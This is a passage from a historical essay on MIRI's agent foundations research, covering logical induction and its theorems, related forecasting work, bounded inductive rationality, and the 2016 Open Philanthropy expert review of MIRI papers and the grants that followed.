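Each sentence in a sequence states that a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions of the digits grow so fast that no efficient program can calculate the digit in the nth sentence by day n. If, as seems likely, no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, about one in ten of the sentences will turn out to be true.

If the market keeps pricing these sentences at 5 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait until the deductive process settles it, and then buy another. After 1,000 purchases, the trader has spent $50 and collected about $100. If the price is 15 cents, the trader sells instead, takes in $150 and pays out about $100. The trader gains about $50 in either case and can repeat this forever with only one unsettled share at a time. Traders can't exploit a logical inductor this way, so its price for the nth sentence on day n must approach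 10 cents. Each sentence's price later moves to $1 or zero when that digit has been calculated.

If an efficient program could find a pattern in the digits, a trader using that pattern would profit from the 10-cent price, and prices would have to follow the pattern instead. The 10% probability therefore depends on what polynomial-time programs can discover.

The example also suggests how slow the process might be. This trader has to wait for one share to settle before it buys the next, and calculating a very distant digit could take longer than any computer would last. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to make the proofs easy. Cleverer traders would correct prices sooner, but the criterion doesn't limit how long the correction can take.

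### How the algorithm finds its prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market can withstand every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it by building one.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts a program off when it exceeds the time limit set by its polynomial. The kth trader joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.

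The algorithm then gives each trader a budget. A version with a budget of b dollars copies the original trader's orders, but shrinks any order that could push its losses past b in some plausible world. It stops trading if the money runs out. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a version with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades.

A "trading firm" combines all of these versions, with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ for trader k on budget b. Since each version can lose at most b dollars, the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader made unlimited profits, so would the firm, because it would receive a fixed fraction of them and lose at most $2 elsewhere. The algorithm therefore only needs to keep the firm from making unlimited profits.

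It does this by choosing prices based on how the firm would respond to them. Suppose the firm would order 0.5 − 5p shares of a single sentence at a price of p dollars. It would buy a quarter of a share at 5 cents and sell half a share at 20 cents. At 10 cents it wouldn't trade, so the algorithm sets the price at 10 cents.

With many sentences, each order can depend on all the prices. The algorithm is based on a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm can't profit, because it buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing.

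A computer may be unable to write the fixed point exactly, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Because these gains add up to less than $1 over all time, the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

Continuity also prevents paradoxes, such as the one posed by the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Continuous traders must pass through a price at which they do neither. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the day-n price of the nth sentence converges to 50 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader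 can tell which side it will fall on.

### The main theorems

Most of the theorems have proofs of one kind: if the market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it.

- **Convergence.** The price of every sentence settles down to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.
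- **Timely learning.** Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, which may be very hard to prove. The day-n price of the nth theorem approaches $1, even if its shortest proof is astronomically long.
- **Calibration.** Take all the sentences that the market prices at about 80% on their assigned days. If the fraction of them that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%.
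- **Self-trust.** Ask the market how likely φ is, supposing that its own later probability for φ will be above 95%. The answer is, roughly, at least 95%, even if φ looks unlikely today.

Timely learning is the most surprising of these. A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms can't prove this in general. Each individual case, "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", can still be proved by running the program. The market comes to price these cases near $1 well before anyone could check them this way. Prices also reflect relations between sentences. For large n, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to about $1, whatever the individual prices are.

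The condition in the calibration theorem is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether each block is all true or all false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the next block, of 10,000, is false, the figure drops to 10% or less. So a reasoner who gave the best possible probabilities would look badly calibrated most of the time.

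Self-trust matters for the problem of Vingean reflection, where Gödel's second incompleteness theorem was the obstacle. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic can't avoid the theorem, and the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" always stays below 1. However, for any number of steps that a program can name, it comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the axioms yield no contradiction within that many steps. It also defers to its own future probabilities, except on paradoxical sentences about them. This is a real advance on the formal version of the problem, but it concerns a reasoner's trust in later versions of itself, and an agent that builds a successor of a different design would need more.

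### What the result leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. They compared it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor and did not expect anyone to run it.

"Logical Induction" proves that no logical inductor can come with a computable guarantee of its speed. Suppose a program could name a day after which the price of any given provable sentence would stay above 99 cents, and could do the same for 99.9 cents and every figure closer to $1. We could then test whether any sentence has a proof by searching for one while watching for a price that is still too low after its deadline. If the sentence has a proof, the search finds it. If it doesn't, its price converges to something below $1 and eventually misses a deadline. But no such test can exist for any theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

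The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If every price in a logical inductor were set to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day gives traders only a finite profit. A user with finite time therefore can't infer much from a system meeting the criterion. In my example with digits, a market could charge 90 cents for each of the first million sentences and still meet it.

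Logical induction also doesn't explain how an agent should act. The algorithm works through all sentences in its own order and can't concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues also couldn't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and MIRI's work on decision theory needs those answers.

"Logical Induction" suggests a practical experiment: choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, use gradient descent to find approximately stable prices, and see whether the result respects logical patterns. Such an experiment would have suited a machine learning conference better than the theorems did.

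### Earlier work on calibrated and defensive forecasting

A learning theorist would recognise much of this construction. Statisticians and economists had long studied games in which a forecaster tries to pass every test in some class. In 1982 Philip Dawid showed that people with coherent probabilities must expect their own forecasts to be well calibrated. But an adversary can defeat any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in the 1990s that forecasters can avoid this defeat by randomising. At COLT in 2004, Sham Kakade and Foster showed that a forecaster can also succeed without randomising, provided the tests vary continuously with the forecast.

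Logical induction's closest relative is defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. A sceptic announces a continuous rule S, where S(p) is the number of $1 tickets on rain that the sceptic will buy at price p. The forecaster then chooses a price p. The sceptic gains S(p) × (1 − p) if it rains and loses S(p) × p if it stays dry. The forecaster chooses a price where S(p) is zero, if there is one. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is either positive everywhere, and the forecaster sets the price at 1, or negative everywhere, and the forecaster sets it at 0. In all three cases, the sceptic makes no money whether or not it rains.

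This is the pricing step of the logical induction algorithm for a single sentence. Brouwer's theorem extends it to many sentences, and the idea of combining a whole class of tests into one opponent was also familiar. The 2016 paper's contribution was to apply these ideas to logic. A rain forecast can be checked the next day, but a mathematical sentence may take any length of time to settle, or may never settle. The logical version must therefore value holdings over plausible worlds, keep every trader within a budget while its bets are open, and price sentences that refer to the prices themselves. In gaining this generality, it loses the explicit error bounds that work on forecasting usually provides.

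The paper's survey of related work covers logic, philosophy and AI in about two pages. It credits a 2012 study by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on learning through prediction markets, and traces calibration back to Pascal. It does not discuss defensive forecasting or the results of Foster and his co-authors. The omission doesn't affect the proofs, but it meant that learning theorists had to work out for themselves how the paper related to earlier work and which parts were new. A co-author from learning theory would probably have added the comparison.

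Later work has begun to connect the two literatures. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) cites the logical induction paper alongside work by Dawid and by Kakade and Foster.

### Publication at TARK

The full paper is more than 120 pages long, most of it proofs. It built on two shorter MIRI papers from the same year, and in 2017 a machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably for Open Philanthropy. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) was the first peer-reviewed version, a fifteen-page paper at TARK, the conference on rationality and knowledge. It stated the criterion and the main theorems but left the proofs and the algorithm to the longer paper.

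The new title suited an audience of logicians and philosophers who study knowledge. They use "logical omniscience" for the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, and many regard it as a defect of their models. The short version also compared the method with logics that describe how limited agents update their beliefs. It conceded that the way a logical inductor updates is "not very transparent", and that someone might still find a more principled account.

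TARK therefore accepted the work within a year, although none of its authors was a professor. This is evidence against the idea that forum-originated work needed a senior champion to get through peer review at all. It fits the explanation that the main machine learning conferences favor methods that people can run, or at least rates of convergence, whereas this paper had proved that no computable rate exists.

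### From beliefs to decisions

The most substantial extension, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), came six years later from two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and a MIRI researcher. It addresses how an agent with limited computing power should choose, as well as what it should believe. Vincent Conitzer was an established professor, so the problem now had a senior academic working on it.

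An agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate each option's payoff and chooses the highest can avoid a good option forever, as Garrabrant explained in a 2017 forum post. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that option A has a low payoff, so it always takes option B. Bets on A's payoff are then never settled, and no trader can profit by correcting the mistake. The agent could sometimes choose at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues didn't think a theory of rationality should require this.

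Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it picks one option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

1. Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must have tested the hypothesis by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

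The definition refers only to rewards that the agent receives, not to rewards it would have received from options it did not take.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known payment x, or take a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. That promise always holds, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average in tests, so the estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5, and by the first condition its average reward must match them. This requires the agent to nearly always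 take the payment when x is above 0.5 and the bet when x is below it.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that overpromise go broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis i. The allowances in round 100 then total only about 0.016, so they hardly distort the estimates. But the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so even one that has failed many times can eventually afford another test.

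This agent needs far less computation than logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the agent can't run within the same limit as its hypotheses. But the guarantees still apply only in the long run, and the agent considers only its immediate reward in each round.

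### The folk theorem

The theory also covers agents that play against each other. In game theory, a folk theorem describes the wide range of outcomes self-interested players can sustain. The usual versions concern repeated games, in which players cooperate because they fear later punishment. A BRIA ignores the future, so that explanation doesn't apply here.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A player can therefore guarantee at least 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee alone, there are two BRIAs whose choices come arbitrarily close to it in the long run. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern, since it gives each player 0.7. Conversely, any BRIA that considers some very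 simple hypotheses ends up with at least its guaranteed amount on average.

Cooperation can last because the agents judge defection by the rewards it actually earns. A hypothesis might recommend defecting and predict a reward of 0.9. If the other agent also happens to defect in the rounds where the first agent tests it, the reward is 0.3 and the first agent trusts the hypothesis less. Standard learning methods instead compare each reward with what defection would have earned against the same move, and they always end up defecting.

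The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Some pairs of BRIAs will settle on mutual cooperation and others on something much worse, and the theorem gives no way to tell which pairs will cooperate. The theory also lacks the main strength of logical induction, its guarantee that beliefs about related statements are consistent with each other. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether one theory could combine the strengths of both, but conjectured that a logical inductor with some randomisation could serve as the basis for a BRIA.

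This paper also appeared at TARK. Work on the problem now had a senior co-author, an algorithm that needed less computation and a connection to the large literature on learning from rewards, yet it reached the same specialist audience as before. This suggests that poor fit, rather than the lack of a champion, kept the problem from a wider audience. The evidence is weak, though, because authors choose where to send their work and TARK suits a paper on rational choice and games.

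### Uses in 2026

Recent interest has come mainly from theorists. In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to other mathematicians to work on the subject. Levine (2026) considers programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. An agent that relies on proof must either prove that the other program will cooperate or treat its cooperation as unproved. Levine presents logical induction as a way for the agent to assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" while it has no proof. This is close to the use MIRI had in mind, but the open problem Levine poses at the end of the discussion is about the length of proofs, not logical inductors.

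Philosophers have continued to study the underlying question in their own terms. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of computable inductive logics, draws on Rudolf Carnap, Haim Gaifman, Hacking and Daniel Garber. Garrabrant and colleagues had also cited all four. Logical uncertainty had academic supporters long before LessWrong existed. MIRI contributed a particular solution, which logicians, philosophers and learning theorists were best placed to judge, but few of them selected papers for the main machine learning conferences.

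## The 2016 expert review of five agent foundations papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, and first asked a dozen experts to assess MIRI's mathematics. Their reviews are the closest thing to a test of the three explanations for why agent foundations stayed outside the main conferences. The experts weren't selecting papers for a conference, so they could still rate a good result highly if it addressed an unfashionable question. Open Philanthropy also asked separately about novelty, technical quality, difficulty and significance, so the reviews show which of these each reviewer found lacking.

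### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped MIRI with.

Four of the five results were papers. One described a way for a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs, and the other three dealt with logical uncertainty. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

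The technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the external reviewers. Each paper had two external reviews except the one on theorem proving, which had one because few people had the right background. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, heard about logical induction in person and wrote their own reviews of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. Finally, the advisers and the funder's staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

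Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. The reviews cover the theorem-proving paper and two of the papers on logical uncertainty.

### A program that trusts its successor

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains why a program might need to rely on proofs, using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The system requires a proof that an update is safe before installing it. The designers of the original system can vouch for it only if they know that whatever it proves is true. Logicians call the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" a reflection principle.

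Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of ordinary strength can prove this principle for itself. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that such a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. An agent that relied on proof would therefore have to reach each of a successor's conclusions itself before trusting it, which would defeat the purpose of building a smarter successor.

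A stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is sound. But if each version of a program has to reason in a weaker system than the version before it, eventually no weaker system will be left.

Fallenstein, at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar, at Cambridge, worked on this problem in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They represented one copy of HOL (inner HOL) inside another (outer HOL). In outer HOL they assumed the existence of a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", an infinity too large to reach by building up from smaller ones. This let them construct a model of inner HOL. Anything that inner HOL proves is true in the model, and their software shows, for a given formula, that truth in the model matches truth in outer HOL. These steps give reflection, meaning that if inner HOL proves the formula, the formula holds in outer HOL.

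Outer HOL still has to assume more than inner HOL. If proofs in inner HOL may assume n of these large cardinals, one inside the next, outer HOL must assume n + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this using model polymorphism, a technique from earlier MIRI work that counts updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that t nested large cardinals exist. The operating system installs version v only if it receives a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).

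To show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, the designers assume L(t + 1). The first update comes with a proof that, if L(t) holds, the update is safe for t more updates. Trusting that proof requires one more cardinal than L(t) provides, and L(t + 1) supplies it, so the designers can conclude that the update is safe for the remaining t updates. The original system is therefore safe for t + 1. The designers have now proved about the original system what that system requires of its successor, so the successor can use the same argument about the next version. To cover chains of any length, the designers must assume L(t) for every t, which set theorists can justify with a stronger assumption fairly common in their field.

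Fallenstein and Kumar automated the construction but did not build a self-replacing system. According to MIRI, Fallenstein worried that people who studied only the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The implementation revealed problems that the theory had not suggested. The most important came from the way HOL states a theorem for many types of object at once.

### Three approaches to logical uncertainty

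*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from a standard ideal, a coherent probability assignment. Such an assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No program can achieve this, but a program can approach it by revising its probabilities over many rounds. Such a program could still assign a nonsensical probability to a sentence until it found a proof.

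To prevent this, *Inductive Coherence* sets three conditions. They concern lists of sentences that some program can write out in polynomial time.

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence in round n settles down to a limit.
3. If, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the nth sentences on three lists is true, their three probabilities in round n add up to 1 in the limit. The axioms need not settle which one it is.

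The third condition implies that if one list consists of theorems and the other two of contradictions, the probability of the nth theorem must approach 1 as n grows, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the conditions. It generates random programs, treats their output as claims, and discards any it can show to be inconsistent with those it has already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the algorithm eventually accepts it.

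These conditions do not ensure that a distant digit of π is assigned a 10% probability of being a 7. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses that part of the problem. Its forecaster is given the results of short computations and predicts the results of longer ones, so the delay before its predictions can be checked keeps growing.

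Adding up forecasters' errors, the usual way to compare them, can mislead when outcomes are revealed after long delays. Suppose forecasters predict a series of fair coins. They predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and the fourth 1,000 times, and they see each coin only after their last prediction of it. The best forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction, or about 278 over the 1,111 predictions. A forecaster who is always certain of heads has a total error of at most 111 if the fourth coin lands heads, and at least 1,000 if it lands tails. If another forecaster is always certain of tails, then after every coin one of these two has a much lower total error than the forecaster who says 50%. A method that follows whoever has the best record will therefore be almost certain about the next coin, and wrong half the time.

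The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions they made after learning the result of the previous prediction in the comparison. In the example this leaves one prediction per coin. The gambler's average loss is then 0.5 and the sensible forecaster's is 0.25, so the gambler soon falls behind. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor proved that if some forecaster gives the best possible predictions on part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same values. They also gave limits on how long this takes, but wrote that calling them weak "is an understatement".

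EvOp, in turn, does not ensure that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The two papers interested MIRI's researchers as a pair because the simplest algorithm for respecting logic and the simplest algorithm for learning frequencies seemed incompatible. Their attempts to combine the algorithms led to the logical induction theorem.

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, took a different route, through the theory of computational complexity. The reviewers saw an unfinished draft called "Optimal Predictors". In the finished version, Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagined a friend who offers 10 to 1 that the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is not prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 22%, so the bet is worth taking. (It loses, because the number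 is 271 × 28,099.)

Kosoy wanted to define the best probability that someone with limited computing power could give. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, a probability distribution over them for each size k, and a program P that answers with probabilities in polynomial time. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k),

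where ε(k) shrinks to almost nothing as k grows. Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are well calibrated, they add up for mutually exclusive events, and they multiply for events that are independent as far as a fast program can tell.

They also exist for the broad class of problems where a fast program can generate practice questions along with estimates of the answers that are right on average. The algorithm tries every short program on the practice questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. This is a standard technique in statistical learning theory, so Kosoy's paper was perhaps the most likely of those in the review to interest researchers in that field. MIRI announced the finished version in December 2016, after Open Philanthropy had made its decision.

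### The objections and Soares's replies

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the public reviews point by point. Several reviewers did not see why MIRI had chosen these problems. One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who worked on decision-making with limited computing power, was enthusiastic about the general area but thought the paper's conditions were arbitrary. The reviewer saw no reason to care about lists in which each sentence implies the next, and no obvious way to include a decision-maker's prior beliefs. The other external reviewer wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

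Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied an example. Some earlier methods treat the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic as independent claims, so they give all the axioms together a probability of zero and can't reason from them. But he defended the choice of problems, writing that MIRI looked for questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science because some of them might turn out to be easy once somebody tried. This explains why the reviewers were puzzled but doesn't show that the problems were important.

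Reviewers also found gaps in the papers' use of earlier work. They thought *Inductive Coherence* should have discussed proof complexity and E. Mark Gold's work on learning languages in the limit. One reviewer of the delays paper listed nine relevant works, some of which the paper had missed, and said it had wrongly described a 2013 ICML paper as requiring bounded delays. The reviewer also thought existing definitions would have served well, and asked why the paper ignored the simplest method in the field, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors.

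Soares replied that the differences from standard online learning were deliberate but conceded that the notation was needlessly unusual because "we aren't natives to this subfield". He was right about the simple method, because the gamblers in the coin example would mislead it. But the revised paper still describes the 2013 work as assuming bounded delays.

The second external reviewer raised a subtler problem with the coin example. Researchers often measure a forecaster against the rival with the best expected record, and the 50% forecast does well by that standard. Garrabrant and colleagues instead measured the forecaster against whichever rival had the best record at the time, which is always one of the gamblers. Their result that no forecaster can match its rivals therefore depends on this choice of standard. Soares did not dispute the point and said he agreed with almost all of this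 review.

Other objections concerned results that hold only in the limit. Someone who must make a decision soon can't know whether the current probability of a sentence is close to its final value. An adviser added that a program could satisfy the criterion in *Inductive Coherence* while assigning certainty to a false sentence, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's known tendency toward overconfidence. Soares agreed that this was valuable research, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. The objection about limits applies equally to logical induction, because Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that there can be no computable guarantee of how fast it converges.

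The algorithms were also extremely slow. A reviewer calculated that the one in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Soares took this mainly to mean "computable", which was progress because earlier ideals of inductive reasoning could not run on any computer. That answer is fair for a theory of ideal reasoning but less convincing for the delays paper, which is about reasoning without enough computing power. One reviewer called it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to approach that subject with unlimited computation.

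The most concrete criticism was that the main proof in the delays paper had gaps. One step applied a bound valid for a number fixed in advance to a number that depends on chance. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications. The revised proof sums the bound over every value the number could take, much as the reviewer had suggested.

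The advisers mainly doubted whether this research would matter for AI systems that learn from data. They expected such systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. One adviser also suggested easier ways around the Gödel obstacle, such as letting a program trust its successors for a large but finite number of generations. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, but argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably fail too. He thought limited trust of this kind would treat only a symptom of the underlying problem, which was that no theory explained how a reasoner could sensibly trust itself.

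He traced the disagreement to how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and to whether basic research could change the kind of AI that people built first. Reviewing individual papers could not have settled either question. Dewey set out his own doubts in a 2017 essay.

### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the external reviewers would think of each paper, using a scale with "meh" as the middle category.

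| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving (HOL) | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, very favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both unimpressed |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both unfavourable |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not public |

Soares was most wrong about the HOL paper. He expected most readers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. The reviewer, who clearly knew the field, called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone. As far as the reviewer knew, no earlier system could support such a tower of programs reasoning about programs in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of the delays paper thought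 an expert could reproduce its results in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

Soares's forecasts for the other two public papers were more accurate. He expected readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find it clear and correct but to wonder what it was for, and its first external reviewer reacted almost exactly that way. He also predicted that reviewers would fault the delays paper for ignoring standard simplifications. But he said he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws in it, and the gaps in its proof were at least close to serious flaws.

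His forecast for *Inductive Coherence* drew on reviews from IJCAI, a large general AI conference, so MIRI had apparently submitted the paper there. The forum habit of not submitting to conferences doesn't seem to explain this paper's absence from them.

Soares also forecast the advisers' opinions. He put the chance that they would see good progress by MIRI's own standards at 50% for the HOL paper and 45% for *Inductive Coherence*, but the chance that they would consider the work important to AI risk at only 15% and 20%. One adviser called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but "less promising than usual" as safety research. The other thought it about as promising as most AI safety research.

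Yudkowsky had argued in advance that difficulty was the wrong thing to measure. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to be simple at their core, and to seem obvious to reviewers who had not struggled with the problem. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. His argument has some merit, since a good definition often looks obvious afterwards. But it makes MIRI's work hard to assess, because easy and hard results could then both count in its favour. It also doesn't address whether the definitions were useful, which some reviewers questioned.

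Kumar, a co-author of the HOL paper, was a major contributor to HOL and had already worked on formalising it within itself, and the paper appeared at a conference for that community. By contrast, none of the delays paper's authors came from online learning, and the reviewers' complaints about literature, notation and proofs are the kind that a co-author from the field could have dealt with. This supports the view that MIRI's work suffered from a lack of academic collaborators. That explanation doesn't fit the complaints about relevance, which the HOL paper also received.

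### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper a notable exception. Optimal Predictors received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

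The review is evidence for the weak-ideas explanation, and it doesn't depend on the tastes of conference reviewers. MIRI had warned that outsiders would need long conversations to appreciate the work and would probably be unimpressed whether or not it was good. Most of the reviewers had no such conversations, but Dewey had many, and Open Philanthropy's staff remained unconvinced.

But the sample was small, and the selection probably made MIRI look weaker than it was. The comparison with a graduate student covers five results, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do, and Soares thought two of them were interesting mainly in combination. Open Philanthropy also left out a paper on the grain of truth problem, which concerns agents that must model one another. Soares had listed it among MIRI's top results and given it a more than 40% chance of a good external verdict, higher than for any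 paper in the review. UAI accepted it that year. The paper built on earlier work with Christiano, which may be why Open Philanthropy left it out.

The reviews are also anonymous, so readers can't check a reviewer's expertise or whether the reviewer already had a view of MIRI. Some reviewers left several questions blank, and one admitted to having looked at other MIRI papers "not very carefully". The reviews of Optimal Predictors and logical induction, probably the most ambitious of the five results, are not public.

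Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was uncertain about its assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about them. It wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in AI safety, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail long before most others. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review.

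Besides its reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with academia and little practical experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. If so, MIRI's reputation may have discouraged potential sponsors before they had assessed its theorems.

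### One favourable review and a larger grant

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years, but in 2017 it instead awarded the institute $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times the previous annual amount and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy wrote that the field generally regarded this person as outstanding, and that it had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

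The funder had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

The episode shows how much a single respected supporter could matter, at least to a funder. The favourable review concerned a much stronger result that MIRI had finished in the meantime, so it doesn't show that the earlier papers had lacked only a supporter. Because the researcher remained anonymous, the endorsement could not give other academics a reason to read the paper, as a sponsor's would have.

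## Functional decision theory and the philosophers

MIRI's decision theory had mixed results in philosophy. One philosophy journal rejected the main paper on functional decision theory (FDT), and another published a paper that defended FDT and had a philosopher as co-author. Philosophy journals regularly publish arguments without experiments or immediate use, so this mixed record suggests that a preference for experiments was not the only thing keeping forum-originated problems out of academia. Related questions then entered computer science under a senior professor, mostly without FDT.

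### Three answers to Newcomb's problem

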